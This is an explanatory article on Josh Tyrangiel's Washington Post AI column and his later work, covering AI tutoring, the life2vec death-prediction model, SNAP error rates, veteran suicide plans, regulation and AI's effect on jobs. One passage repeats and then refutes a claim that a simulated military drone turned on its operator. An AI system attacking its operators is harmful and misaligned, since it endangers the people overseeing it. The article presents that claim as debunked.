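# Josh Tyrangiel's artificial intelligence column in The Washington Post

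## How the column began and what it covered, 2023 to 2024

Josh Tyrangiel, an American journalist and former magazine editor, wrote a regular column on artificial intelligence for The Washington Post in 2023 and 2024. It ran in Washington Post Opinions, the commentary section, which is separate from the newsroom. In the best-known column, from March 2024, he urged the US government to use AI throughout its work. He later developed the series into a book, *AI for Good* (2026).

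Tyrangiel had not held a technology job before the column. According to Bloomberg CityLab's *Josh Tyrangiel*, a short biography from the column's years, he started at the music magazines Vibe and Rolling Stone and produced news at MTV. At Time he rose from staff writer to deputy managing editor. He became editor of Bloomberg Businessweek in 2009, won a National Magazine Award there, and later oversaw all of Bloomberg's media output as chief content officer. He then created Vice News Tonight, a news programme that HBO broadcast from 2016 to 2019. He came to AI with long practice in explaining business and power to people who do not follow either closely.

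David Shipley, who edited the Post's opinion pages, commissioned the column. *AI For Good* (2026), a News Items podcast interview with Tyrangiel, dates the hiring to shortly after Shipley took over and puts the word "cover" in quotation marks, presumably because covering a subject is more a reporter's task than a columnist's. Shipley was expanding the section at the time. It added seven writers in January 2023, and he spoke of reaching "an even broader readership", according to an announcement reprinted in *WaPo Opinion adds seven contributors* (Ahmed, 2023). Tyrangiel recalls that his offer came in 2023 and was for a year of columns. He says the reason was that journalists could not explain the technology and readers were angry about it.

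There is good evidence that the column began in 2023, though neither of the two sources for that date gives a month. Chafkin (2026), in *AI For Good*, a review of the book for The New York Times, dates the column to 2023 and 2024. The podcast host Pablo Torre, introducing an interview with Tyrangiel in spring 2024, wrote that the job had begun "last year". Torre was writing while the column was still running and had no reason to misstate the date. Other accounts often place the column in 2024, probably because all the firmly dated pieces are from that year.

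Tyrangiel reports that he settled on a method for the column after about eight weeks. He decided to set aside AI companies' valuations and predictions of paradise or extinction, and to look for people who were using the technology in health care, education and government. Readers without technical training could judge this material, such as whether a school district found a tutoring program useful. But a writer who looks for people fixing things with AI will mostly meet people who believe it works, and will learn less about how often similar projects fail.

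### Two kinds of software under one name

Tyrangiel used "AI" for at least two technologies that work quite differently, and his arguments are hard to weigh without separating them.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It splits text into small units called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It uses the tokens so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check the answer against a record of the facts, so a model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers can reduce hallucinations, for instance by having the model search documents before it answers, but they have not eliminated them.

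Data-integration software combines records from many sources into one view that people can act on. Tyrangiel's standard example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme begun in 2020 to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. In PBS's *Josh Tyrangiel* (2024), a television interview, he described software that drew on thousands of data inputs, from drug makers and truckers to state agencies, so that officials could see, for example, whether the country had enough plastic for vials. Such a system can be wrong if a warehouse enters a bad figure or two databases count the same shipment twice. But an official can trace that sort of error to a particular record, which is seldom possible with an error in a language model's sentence.

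In the same interview, Tyrangiel linked the two kinds of software by saying "A.I. is math", meaning that it calculates probabilities over language and structured data. That description is fair, but the success of one kind of software is not necessarily evidence for the other. Walter Isaacson, who was interviewing him, pointed out that large language models had arrived as a major advance only after Warp Speed.

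Hallucination also came up in Tyrangiel's Post interview with Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. Rappler's *Tim Cook says Apple Intelligence not completely spared from AI hallucinations* (2024) dates the interview to 11 June 2024, when Apple was presenting a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Tyrangiel asked Cook how confident he was that these features would not hallucinate. Cook said he expected very high-quality answers, but 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook* quotes him as adding, "I would never claim that it's 100 percent."

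### The columns

The Lyceum Agency, which books Tyrangiel as a speaker, lists five of his Post columns without dates. They are the March 2024 column on government and columns on college dropouts, a coming battle over AI, a model that predicts death, and hallucinations. Lyceum Agency's *Josh Tyrangiel* also calls him the newspaper's "first-ever AI columnist", though the agency has a commercial interest in promoting him.

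The dropout column, "College Students Are Dropping Out in Droves. Two Sisters, and AI, Might Fix That", is about a company that uses AI to help universities check in regularly with students and support them so that more stay enrolled, according to UT Austin's *The University of AI*, a podcast page with a reading list. The company is probably EdSights, which the sisters Carolina and Claudia Recchi founded. In Startland News' *Why are college students dropping out?* (2019), Carolina Recchi said that the average university loses about $10 million because of students who drop out, and that universities had asked the company to help them save that revenue. The figure comes from a founder with a product to sell, but it does explain why a university would pay for such a service, apart from any concern for the students.

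"A Mothra vs. Godzilla Battle Looms Over AI" seems to have dealt with the lawsuit in which The New York Times accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of using its copyrighted articles. Best of AI's *Is AI a wolf?* (2024), a summary of a Post newsletter from 6 February 2024, describes Tyrangiel as giving AI the edge in the legal fight. This indirect account gives the column's approximate date but is weak evidence of what it argued. For "Someday Soon, We'll Miss AI's Hallucinations", the agency provides only the title, which is too ambiguous to show what the column argued.

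The column "An 'education legend' has created an AI that will change your mind about AI" is missing from the agency's list. It was about Khanmigo, the AI tutor and teaching assistant that the non-profit Khan Academy built on OpenAI's models. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs summarised the column in *AI tutoring is ready for prime time* at the start of March 2024. According to her summary, Khan Academy supplied the model with its own lesson plans, essays and sample problems, and its founder, Sal Khan, and his colleagues then spent hours retraining it to guide pupils patiently instead of handing over answers.

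Tyrangiel tested Khanmigo himself. He told it that his algebra was rusty and received problems of increasing difficulty. When he guessed badly, it reminded him that the aim was to isolate the unknown and asked which operation would remove the "+8" from one side of the equation. He then tried geology, chemistry and a question about racial passing in early twentieth-century America, apparently chosen to provoke a clumsy or slanted answer. He detected no bias in the reply. He also reported on the schools of Hobart, Indiana, which had tried an early version. The superintendent, Peggy Buffington, said that pupils liked getting help without judgment and that teachers saved time on planning. Parents could buy access for up to ten children for $4 a month, and Indiana was putting $2 million into AI tutoring across five products.

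Tyrangiel concluded that Khanmigo was "the best model we have" for developing AI for the public good, as UT Austin quotes him, and the first AI software he was excited for his own children to use. The evidence Jacobs relays, an adult's trial run and a superintendent's good opinion, shows only that the program behaves well and that a school can accept it. Only a comparison of pupils with and without the tutor could show whether children learn more algebra from it. The same reading list includes an article about a technologist who spent years building an AI tutor, decided that the technology was still decades away, and turned to tools for human teachers instead.

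### The death-prediction column and life2vec

"A New AI Predicts When We Die. It Says More About How We Live" was probably about life2vec, a Danish research model. This is inferred from the title and the timing, since the study appeared in Nature Computational Science in December 2023 and the press soon called the model a "death calculator".

The idea behind it is that a life resembles a text, because the order of events such as birth, starting school, moving house and marriage matters much as the order of words does. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to Denmark's detailed registers of work, income, residence and hospital contacts, which cover roughly six million people. The researchers rewrote each entry from 2008 to 2015 as a short sentence in an artificial language. The sentence for a salary payment had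 tokens for the income level (one of 100), job, industry and municipality, among other things. The sentence for a hospital visit had tokens for the diagnosis (one of 704 categories), the type of admission and its urgency. Every event also carried the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. Each person's sentences, placed in order, represented their life. After filtering the registers by age, residence and completeness of records, the researchers had about 3.25 million lives.

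The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, they hid some of the tokens and had the model fill them in, and they also trained it to tell whether events were in the right order. They gave it no information about what any token meant, but by the end of this stage it had placed the 100 income levels in the correct sequence, with the 59th beside the 58th and the 60th. In the second stage, they trained it to predict whether a person who was alive at the start of 2016 would survive the next four years.

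Newspapers reported an accuracy of about 78%, which Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gives for people aged 35 to 65. The figure is easy to misread because half of the people in the study had died between 2016 and 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI 'death calculator' can predict when you die*. In a group like that, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. In the general population, very few people of that age die within four years. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, told Scientific American that simply guessing that everyone will survive is already pretty accurate.

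An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people will die within four years, and a model correctly predicts the outcome for 78% of those who die and 78% of those who live. It flags 78 of the 100 people who die, but also 2,178 of the 9,900 survivors. Someone predicted to die therefore has about a 3.5% chance of dying within four years, which is well above the average of 1% but far below 78%.

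To account for this problem, Savcisens and colleagues scored the model with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance or for always choosing the more common outcome. In the preprint, which tested a somewhat younger group, life2vec scored 0.41. That was far from perfect but 11% better than rival methods, including the life tables that insurers use. The researchers also looked at five deaths among the people the model had rated safest. These were two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack, all hard to foresee from a record of jobs and hospital visits.

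Christina Silcox, who directs digital health research at a Duke University policy centre, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job and leave for the Bahamas because of one of these predictions. She was commenting on the whole field of predicting life outcomes, not on the Danish team's methods. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on insurance risk, objected that life2vec's results sorted people into dead and not dead, whereas actuaries give a person a risk score that allows for uncertainty.

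The second half of the column's title fits the study better than the first. Savcisens and colleagues found that a high income or a managerial job moved the predictions towards survival, while being male, doing skilled manual work or having a psychiatric diagnosis moved them towards death. Flam (2024), a science columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, likewise concluded from life2vec that poverty and work in which other people hold power over you are associated with an early death, as earlier research had already found. These are correlations, which Savcisens and colleagues offered as a starting point for studies of cause.

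They also barred using the model to profile people or make automated decisions about individuals, and said it would need a fairness audit before it could inform even public policy. Sune Lehmann, the professor at the Technical University of Denmark who spoke for the study, told Scientific American he was comfortable with the work partly because he trusts the Danish government. He would not have wanted to build such a model in the United States, which has no federal data privacy law.

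Doing so now requires less data. Training life2vec from scratch took the records of millions of people, which few countries hold in one place. *LifeSentence* (2026) applied language models to the histories of about 65,000 people and outperformed traditional methods across 18 prediction tasks.

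## The March 2024 case for using AI across the US government

Tyrangiel's best-known column, "Let AI remake the whole U.S. government (and save the country)", starts from the successful delivery of Covid-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. He inferred that officials could run whole agencies with the sort of software used in that operation, and that language models could answer the public's questions about taxes and benefits. He accepted that the models would make mistakes, but wanted people to compare those mistakes with the ones officials already make. He thought the government's purchasing rules and both parties' interests stood in the way. He proposed to begin with veterans and, within a year, halve the number who die by suicide. He went through this argument with Walter Isaacson in the PBS interview of 12 March 2024. Its steps rest on different kinds of evidence, some much stronger than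 others.

### Operation Warp Speed as a model for other agencies

Army General Gustave Perna, who had a background in logistics, oversaw the vaccine operation. As Tyrangiel tells it, Perna came to Washington with three colonels but no plan or money, and concluded after a series of conversations that he needed data-integration software. Palantir supplied the main program, Tiberius, which federal and state officials used to plan where doses would go.

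Tyrangiel gave Perna and this software almost all the credit for getting vaccines to the 50 states at the same time. The case does not support giving them that much credit, because the government had also paid manufacturers to make doses before regulators approved them, and nobody ran the operation without the software for comparison. The software also did not prevent ordinary mistakes. In December 2020, Perna apologised to state governors because his team had told them to expect more doses than it could ship.

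Tyrangiel then called for the same treatment of "entire agencies and functions", a phrase quoted in *WaPo*, a hostile article on the right-wing American news site The National Pulse. His examples included tax collection, public health surveillance, traffic management and disaster preparedness. The comparison with Warp Speed works well for disasters, where officials also need to know quickly where supplies and people are. It works less well for a tax office or a benefits agency. Vaccine doses are largely interchangeable, but benefits staff have to decide how a rule applies to a particular household. Warp Speed also had a single urgent goal, which few agencies have.

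Language models came after the vaccine operation, so the operation is not evidence for them. When Isaacson asked what they would add, Tyrangiel gave other examples.

### Tax questions, food benefits and the 44% figure

Tyrangiel described a "communications layer," a service that private companies had begun to build and that answers questions at any hour and in any language. A taxpayer could ask it whether she qualifies for an exemption, and a SNAP recipient could ask about the delivery of benefits. He acknowledged that language models hallucinate but called them "perfect" for agencies with structured information, citing the tax code as an example.

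Structure does help, because software can look up the relevant rule and give it to the model before it answers. The model still has to match the rule to what the person has told it, and people often leave out the fact that matters, such as a second job. The arithmetic of a tax return needs no language model, since ordinary tax software has done it with fixed rules for decades. A language model would add explanations, which could be very useful to people who, as Isaacson remarked, cannot reach anyone at the tax office by phone. Tyrangiel offered no results from such a service, however.

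Tyrangiel based his argument for accepting imperfect software on SNAP. Isaacson had been "stunned" to read in the column that people get SNAP decisions wrong 44% of the time, and he asked whether AI only had to beat that figure. Tyrangiel agreed, and said Americans were defending a status quo "not worth defending", in which some people go hungry and others receive benefits they do not deserve.

The 44% is a real statistic, but it does not measure this. It is almost certainly the "case and procedural error rate" for the 2022 fiscal year, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) table *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2023) lists as 44.12%. States run SNAP under federal rules, and reviewers check a sample of the cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that reviewers record an error if the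 decision was wrong, if the notice to the household was unclear or late, or if the state did not follow the required procedure. Correctly refusing a family whose income is too high therefore still counts as an error if the letter comes late.

USDA gives a breakdown for the following year, when the rate was 44.5%. Suppose that a state refuses or ends benefits in 1,000 cases and matches the national average:

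- Reviewers would find some fault in 445 cases.
- In 170 of the 1,000, the decision itself would be wrong.
- They would class another 20 decisions as "insufficient", presumably because the file did not settle the matter.
- The other 810 decisions would be right.

At least 255 of the 445 errors would then be correct decisions with a fault in the letter, the timing or the procedure. The share of wrong decisions is about 17%, well under half the share Tyrangiel and Isaacson assumed, but that still means many families wrongly lost or didn't get help with food.

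None of these 1,000 households receives benefits after the decision, so the figure doesn't measure undeserved payments. Those are covered by a separate payment error rate, which was 11.54% in the 2022 fiscal year and consisted mostly of overpayments, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, puts overpayments at 9.84% of benefit dollars. For every $1,000 in benefits, states therefore paid out about $98 too much, and they underpaid other households by about $17. The payment error rate had fallen slightly, to 10.62%, by the 2025 fiscal year, according to USDA (2026).

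Error rates also vary widely between states under the same federal rules. In 2022 the case and procedural error rate was 8% in South Dakota and 80% in the District of Columbia. A comparison with USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) shows that between 2022 and 2024 the rate fell from almost 80% to about 41% in both Kentucky and South Carolina, and rose from 25% to 67% in Utah. Such large changes in two years probably have more to do with forms, deadlines and staffing than with the limits of human judgement. USDA attributed the 2022 payment errors partly to staff shortages at state agencies, where as many as a quarter of posts were vacant. A language model might well help an understaffed office write clear letters on time, but so might a better template. South Dakota's rate suggests that a state can do well without waiting for new technology.

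It is still reasonable to judge a new system, as Tyrangiel does, against the one it would replace rather than against perfection. But that comparison requires a figure for each system, and he had one only for the existing system. He asked whether AI could do better than 44% and answered "For sure". States could test this by running the software on the sample of cases they already re-examine every month.

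They would also have to decide which errors to reduce. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, points out that a state can keep its payment errors low by refusing people who qualify (FRAC, 2026). Congress ended the bonuses for good administration in 2018, and states with high payment error rates now face further financial penalties. A state buying AI under those rules has a strong reason to use it to catch overpayments and much less reason to use it to catch wrongful refusals, which are the more serious part of the 44%.

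### Why the government has trouble with software

Tyrangiel and Isaacson agreed that the government is bad at software of every kind. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Tyrangiel that government was "the perfect enemy of software". People in the industry say that software is never done, because developers keep changing it as they learn what users need. But a civil servant has to ask for money for a finished product and answer for it afterwards. Tyrangiel took his account of the result from Jennifer Pahlka, founder of Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. By her account, purchasing rules are absurd, and managers judge officials by how well they enforce them. Following the rules produces bad software, but an official who takes a chance may have to explain it to Congress. Good people leave, and the cycle starts again.

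Isaacson did not press him on any of this. He had served with Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and he shared the diagnosis. The diagnosis is plausible, but it makes the rest of the plan harder. An agency that cannot buy a working website will have at least as much trouble buying AI, whose errors are difficult to specify in a contract.

Tyrangiel also complained that the government adds rules and never removes them. The SNAP figure is a small example, since reviewers began checking notices and timing only in the 2012 fiscal year, after a new federal rule. The rule added a requirement for state agencies, but it also means that a state must explain to a family, in language the family can understand, why it lost its benefits. Some rules that slow down an agency exist to help the people it deals with, and a reformer has to tell these apart from the useless ones.

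He said that Democrats protect federal jobs, which AI might reduce, and that many Republicans do not want government to work better because they are invested in proving it illegitimate. He gave no evidence for either claim in the interview, though the second looked stronger a year later.

### Halving suicides among veterans

Tyrangiel wanted President Biden to announce a goal on the scale of the vaccine programme, and suggested halving suicides among veterans in one year. The column put the current number at 18 a day, a fair rounding of the most recent count when he wrote. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *2023 National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report* (2023) records 6,392 deaths in 2021, or 17.5 a day, with a peak of 18.4 in 2018. The daily number was again 17.5 in 2023, according to Louisiana Department of Veterans Affairs' *LDVA Shares VA National Veteran Suicide Prevention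 Annual Report Findings*. Air Force Times' *Veteran suicide rate slightly increased, latest report finds* (2026) reported that the suicide rate rose between 2022 and 2023 even as deaths fell slightly, because the number of veterans is shrinking.

Isaacson asked whether this was work for human beings, who have empathy. Tyrangiel agreed and said software should free them to do it. He cited reporting by the news organisation ProPublica on the VA's own inspectors, who had found that staff often misdiagnosed or overlooked signs of mental distress. He proposed giving veterans and those treating them a shared, complete view of each veteran's care, so that a clinician could see, for instance, that a man with severe post-traumatic stress had not heard from anyone lately. He also proposed having a language model check in with veterans by asking how they felt and immediately pass anyone in distress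 to a person.

Both are sensible things to try, and the first needs only the sort of software that worked in Warp Speed. But the promise to halve the total would have been hard to keep, since it meant about 3,200 fewer deaths in a year. Only 38% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2021 had received VA health care that year or the year before, so even if the VA had saved every one of them, the total would have fallen by less than half. Including those who had received VA benefits raises the share to 48.7%, still just short of the goal. The plan could succeed only by also reaching veterans who had no recent contact with the department and whose records it would not have had readily available.

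Firearms were involved in 72% of veteran suicides, compared with 52% of suicides among other adults. The VA concluded that suicides would not fall significantly without work on firearms in particular, and it put secure gun storage first among its recommendations. A check-in might be a chance to raise the subject, but Tyrangiel did not mention it in the interview.

The VA has also used a related idea since 2017. Each month, its REACH VET programme estimates every patient's risk of suicide with a statistical formula that uses 61 inputs from medical records. Staff then contact the clinicians of the 0.1% of patients at highest risk, and the clinicians review those patients' treatment and get in touch with them. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the formula to five months of records from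 2018. Among 6.3 million patients, an average of 179 a month died by suicide, and only three or four of them (about 2%) were on the list of about 6,300 high-risk patients. Patients on the list had about 19 times the risk of other patients. But, as with life2vec's predictions, a greatly increased risk of a rare event is still small, and most deaths occur in the far larger group of patients who are not on the list.

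The outreach does seem to have reduced recorded suicide attempts, by about 5%, but its effect on deaths is unclear. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) compared patients on the list with those just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. They estimated that the risk of suicide over 24 months was 0.92 times what it would otherwise have been, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.68 to 1.24, which is consistent with no effect. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since they calculated that detecting a 10% reduction over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. It is very unlikely to have missed a halving of the risk, because a figure of 0.5 lies outside the range.

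Unlike REACH VET, Tyrangiel's check-ins could go to every patient and would draw on what people say now instead of on old records. They might find some of the 98%, but they would also produce false alarms. If a language model wrongly flagged 1% of VA patients each month, staff would have about 63,000 extra people to call, ten times the number now on the high-risk list. The plan's success would depend as much on how many trained people were available to respond as on the model.

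He also made a more cautious case, telling Isaacson that the government should start with one small use for veterans and learn from it, as developers do. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow with a one-year deadline for halving the deaths.

### Reactions, and the Department of Government Efficiency

The National Pulse saw something "more sinister" in the column's approving reference to Palantir's software in Ukraine, which combines commercial satellite views with data on communications and weapons. It is reasonable to be uneasy about this, because software that gives officials a full picture of a supply chain can also give them a full picture of a person. Tyrangiel writes that veterans should have a "God view" of their own care, a phrase that does little to reassure anyone worried about who else will see that information.

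The article's other objection, that AI-powered drones in US military simulations were known to turn on their human operators, does not hold up. The article named no source for it. The claim probably comes from Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel who told a London conference in May 2023 about a simulated drone that killed its operator. Hamilton soon said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

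The article also quotes Tyrangiel's answer on risk without mentioning a flaw in it. He admitted that there was a risk, but did not think it worse than 18 suicides a day among veterans. This compares the risks of AI with all of the present harm. They should be compared with only the part that AI would prevent, and nobody knew how large that part was.

In 2025 the government began to use AI quickly and on a large scale, though not in the way Tyrangiel had hoped. The second Trump administration replaced the US Digital Service, which had given agencies technical help since the Obama years, with the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Elon Musk led unofficially for its first months. That September, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders reported in Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* that they had found few savings and few examples of successful automation.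 DOGE planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Meanwhile the administration had dismissed independent inspectors general and avoided or ignored privacy and transparency requirements.

Schneier and Sanders are firm critics of the administration, but they blamed "the aims of the people behind" the machines, not the technology. Their list of what a different government might have done is close to Tyrangiel's: translation in all public services, and software that makes a first pass through the documents in disability claims so that fewer people die waiting for a decision. They also wanted agencies to publish how each use of AI met a common set of principles, as Canada does, and independent inspectors to have the power to enforce those principles.

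Tyrangiel thought that the government lacked ambition and feared risk, and that old rules held it back. DOGE was ambitious, had little fear of risk and had no patience with rules, but according to Schneier and Sanders it achieved little for the public. It was not a fair test of his plan, because its leaders set out to shrink the government and he wanted to make it serve people better. If anything, it supports his remark about Republicans. But it shows that removing the obstacles he named is not enough, and in the interview he had said little about what should replace them.

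By 2026 Tyrangiel was calling the idea of letting AI run government "delusional". Two years earlier he had similarly told Isaacson that he did not want AI to make the decisions on SNAP, only to organise the information so that people could decide better. But when Isaacson asked later in the conversation whether the public would accept a machine's judgement on who deserves benefits, Tyrangiel replied, "I think they will for sure," and he thought it was a couple of years away.

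## What Tyrangiel said about AI's risks, regulation and jobs

Tyrangiel is optimistic about particular uses of AI in hospitals, schools and public offices, but he distrusts the companies that make it. Pablo Torre was therefore only partly right when he introduced Tyrangiel to podcast listeners in spring 2024 as someone who saw AI "optimistically", in contrast to technology executives and prophets of doom. In 2026 Tyrangiel told KIRO 7, a Seattle broadcaster, that when people talked about what AI would do, they kept giving him two stock answers, that it would cure cancer or that it might end humanity. He suspected the truth was "something in between".

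### The rules he wanted in March 2024

In his March 2024 PBS interview, Tyrangiel praised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as comprehensive. He liked that it gave much of the most important work to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who he thought understood the subject and had the industry's trust. But he regretted that nobody in politics had set out a larger vision of what AI would mean for society or government.

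He also wanted some basic law by the end of the year, particularly on privacy and deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people). He had heard a proposal to regulate training data and thought it worth pursuing. It would stop developers from using material that made a model discriminate or that they had taken from creators without permission. He said some executives publicly asked for regulation, while others in the industry privately planned to move as fast as they could until it came.

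Isaacson suggested that America might be ahead because it lacked rules. Tyrangiel doubted that it was ahead, and pointed to China and to a state-run language model in Abu Dhabi. Those examples suggest that a country can make progress with heavy state involvement, but they don't show how much a privacy law would hinder an American company, which was closer to Isaacson's point.

Congress missed Tyrangiel's deadline. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, but that is a small part of what he wanted. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order.

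The most ambitious proposal Tyrangiel described was to track advanced chips the way governments track uranium and plutonium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count them because they are physical objects. A regulator would know how many each company or person held, and so who could do something dangerous on a large scale. Tyrangiel attributed the idea to others and did not commit to it. Biden's order already contained a modest version, requiring companies to report very large computing clusters to Raimondo's department, so Tyrangiel was exaggerating a little when he said there was "literally no regulation".

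The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A regulator could track chips to learn who is able to train a powerful model, but would have to catch a dangerous project before training ends.

### The Oprah Winfrey special

Tyrangiel's production company, Backstory Partners, made *AI and the Future of Us*, a one-hour television special with Oprah Winfrey, according to Lyceum Agency. ABC broadcast it on 12 September 2024. In an announcement reproduced by Notebookcheck, ABC said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would explain in plain terms how AI works, and that Bill Gates would describe coming advances in science, health and education and warn of a once-in-a-century effect on jobs.

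Critics objected to the programme before anyone had seen it. Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics* reproduces an Ars Technica report in which one critic called the show an "extended sales pitch" for the industry. Gruber (2024) recorded that Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes scathingly about AI, said the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee should be ashamed of taking part. In *How Oprah will screw up the AI story*, Dash (2024) predicted that the show would treat "AI" as meaning only recent commercial systems built on language models, mostly those in which Altman and Gates had a financial interest.

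The complaint about a sales pitch was partly unfair. The guests also included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, known for warning about the harm technology companies do, and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. But re:verb's *E97* (2024), a podcast episode on public argument recorded after the broadcast, found the same hype in the whole range of guests. People who say AI will transform medicine agree with those who say it will wreck society that it is enormously powerful, and neither group is likely to tell viewers how often it fails at ordinary tasks. Brownlee's demonstration had a similar effect. Winfrey swore in astonishment when software imitated his voice almost instantly, according to Book and Film Globe's *Oprah Meets AI*, whose reviewer sensed "overwhelmed resignation" throughout the hour.

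Dash's prediction is the hardest to reconcile with Tyrangiel's own work. Tyrangiel's favourite example of useful AI, the vaccine software, was not a language model, and he had decided early in the column to focus on the people using the technology rather than on executives' grand predictions. A prime-time special needs famous guests, and the famous people in AI are often executives.

### How his account of jobs changed

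Gates's warning was much stronger than anything Tyrangiel had said about jobs six months earlier. In March 2024 Tyrangiel told Isaacson that most economists he spoke to expected no dramatic change for three to five years. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showed no great reduction even in jobs for translators and transcribers, whom one would expect AI to affect first, though the bureau expected those occupations to shrink greatly in five to ten years. Optimistic economists replied that tractors and industrialisation had also destroyed occupations and that new ones had followed. Tyrangiel found this history reassuring, but he pointed out that an end to drudgery is bad news for people who make their living from it, and he admitted that nobody knew whether the history would repeat itself.

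He returned to the subject in a cover story for The Atlantic, published online in February 2026 as "America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs" and in print as *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2026). He had interviewed dozens of people, including economists, workers and chief executives, according to The Ringer's *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026). According to a passage in Longreads' *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026), people may be fine or better off if the change comes slowly enough and the economy adapts quickly enough, but AI could instead compress years of change into months and affect about 40% of the world's jobs. That percentage appears to be the International Monetary Fund's estimate of jobs "exposed" to AI, which includes jobs that AI would make more productive as well as jobs it might eliminate.

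Tyrangiel explained the economists' disagreement in an April 2026 television interview, Bennett and Jacobson's *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*, and again in May in PBS's *AI for Good?* (2026). Many established economists compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to spread through the American economy. Over a period like that, workers retire or move and new kinds of work appear. A younger group accepts the historical data but thinks the comparison is wrong, because AI is software that can help install itself. They think the change might take only three to five years, and they fear that by the time job losses show up in the statistics, it will be too late to prepare. They want the government to plan for unemployment of 10% or 15%.

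The dates in the two accounts are closer than they look. Five to ten years from 2024 is 2029 to 2034, and three to five years from 2026 is 2029 to 2031. But the expected harm grew from a few vulnerable occupations to the whole labour market.

Some of Tyrangiel's own reporting counts against the faster forecast. The heads of very large companies told him they had spent heavily on AI but could not yet show investors any growth from it, because putting it to use takes time. If AI could install itself, they should have had less trouble. But the same executives also gave him a reason to think jobs could disappear before AI was able to do the work. Investors wanted results in 2026, and a company without gains to show would cut staff instead. An executive who refused might lose his own job after a competitor raised its share price by cutting staff.

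Most of these executives would not speak on the record, so it is hard to check how representative they are. They also told him they might or might not describe the cuts as AI-related, so company announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. Privately, they wanted Congress to regulate AI and pay for retraining, because no company could safely hold back alone. Tyrangiel found that most mainstream lawmakers in Washington were hardly thinking about it.

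He advised workers to try the tools and work out what to trust them with. This may well help individual workers, but it does nothing about the race among employers that he had just described. If a whole office becomes faster, the employer may need fewer people.

### The employment figures at the end of 2026

In May, Isaacson objected that he had been hearing such warnings for three to five years and that the jobs numbers did not support them. Tyrangiel agreed but replied that even the sceptics expected "significant change" by the end of the year, a forecast that can now be compared with the data.

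On the broadest measure, it was wrong. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That figure makes the economy look stronger than it was, because the rate fell only when people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist still called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted work already had it.

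White-collar work looks worse. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that prepares workers for AI, estimated in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the missing jobs to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

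The 1.5 million figure depends on what one assumes would have happened without AI. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used a somewhat different group of industries, extended their growth from 2015 to 2019, and found a gap twice as large. The years after 2015 were good years, whereas a trend that starts in 2005 includes the financial crisis. The researchers who estimated 1.5 million also warned that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it. The starting date of April 2023 supports their warning, since few companies were using language models for much then.

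Raimondo, whom Tyrangiel had praised in 2024, founded RAISE US with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, and it began with more than $500 million. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the group's partners. Because the group was set up to deal with job losses, it has some reason to find them, though its partners have reasons to play them down.

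Studies of young workers disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Stanford economists, uses payroll records to track employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. The first version, in 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. The August 2026 revision again found the greatest effect on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

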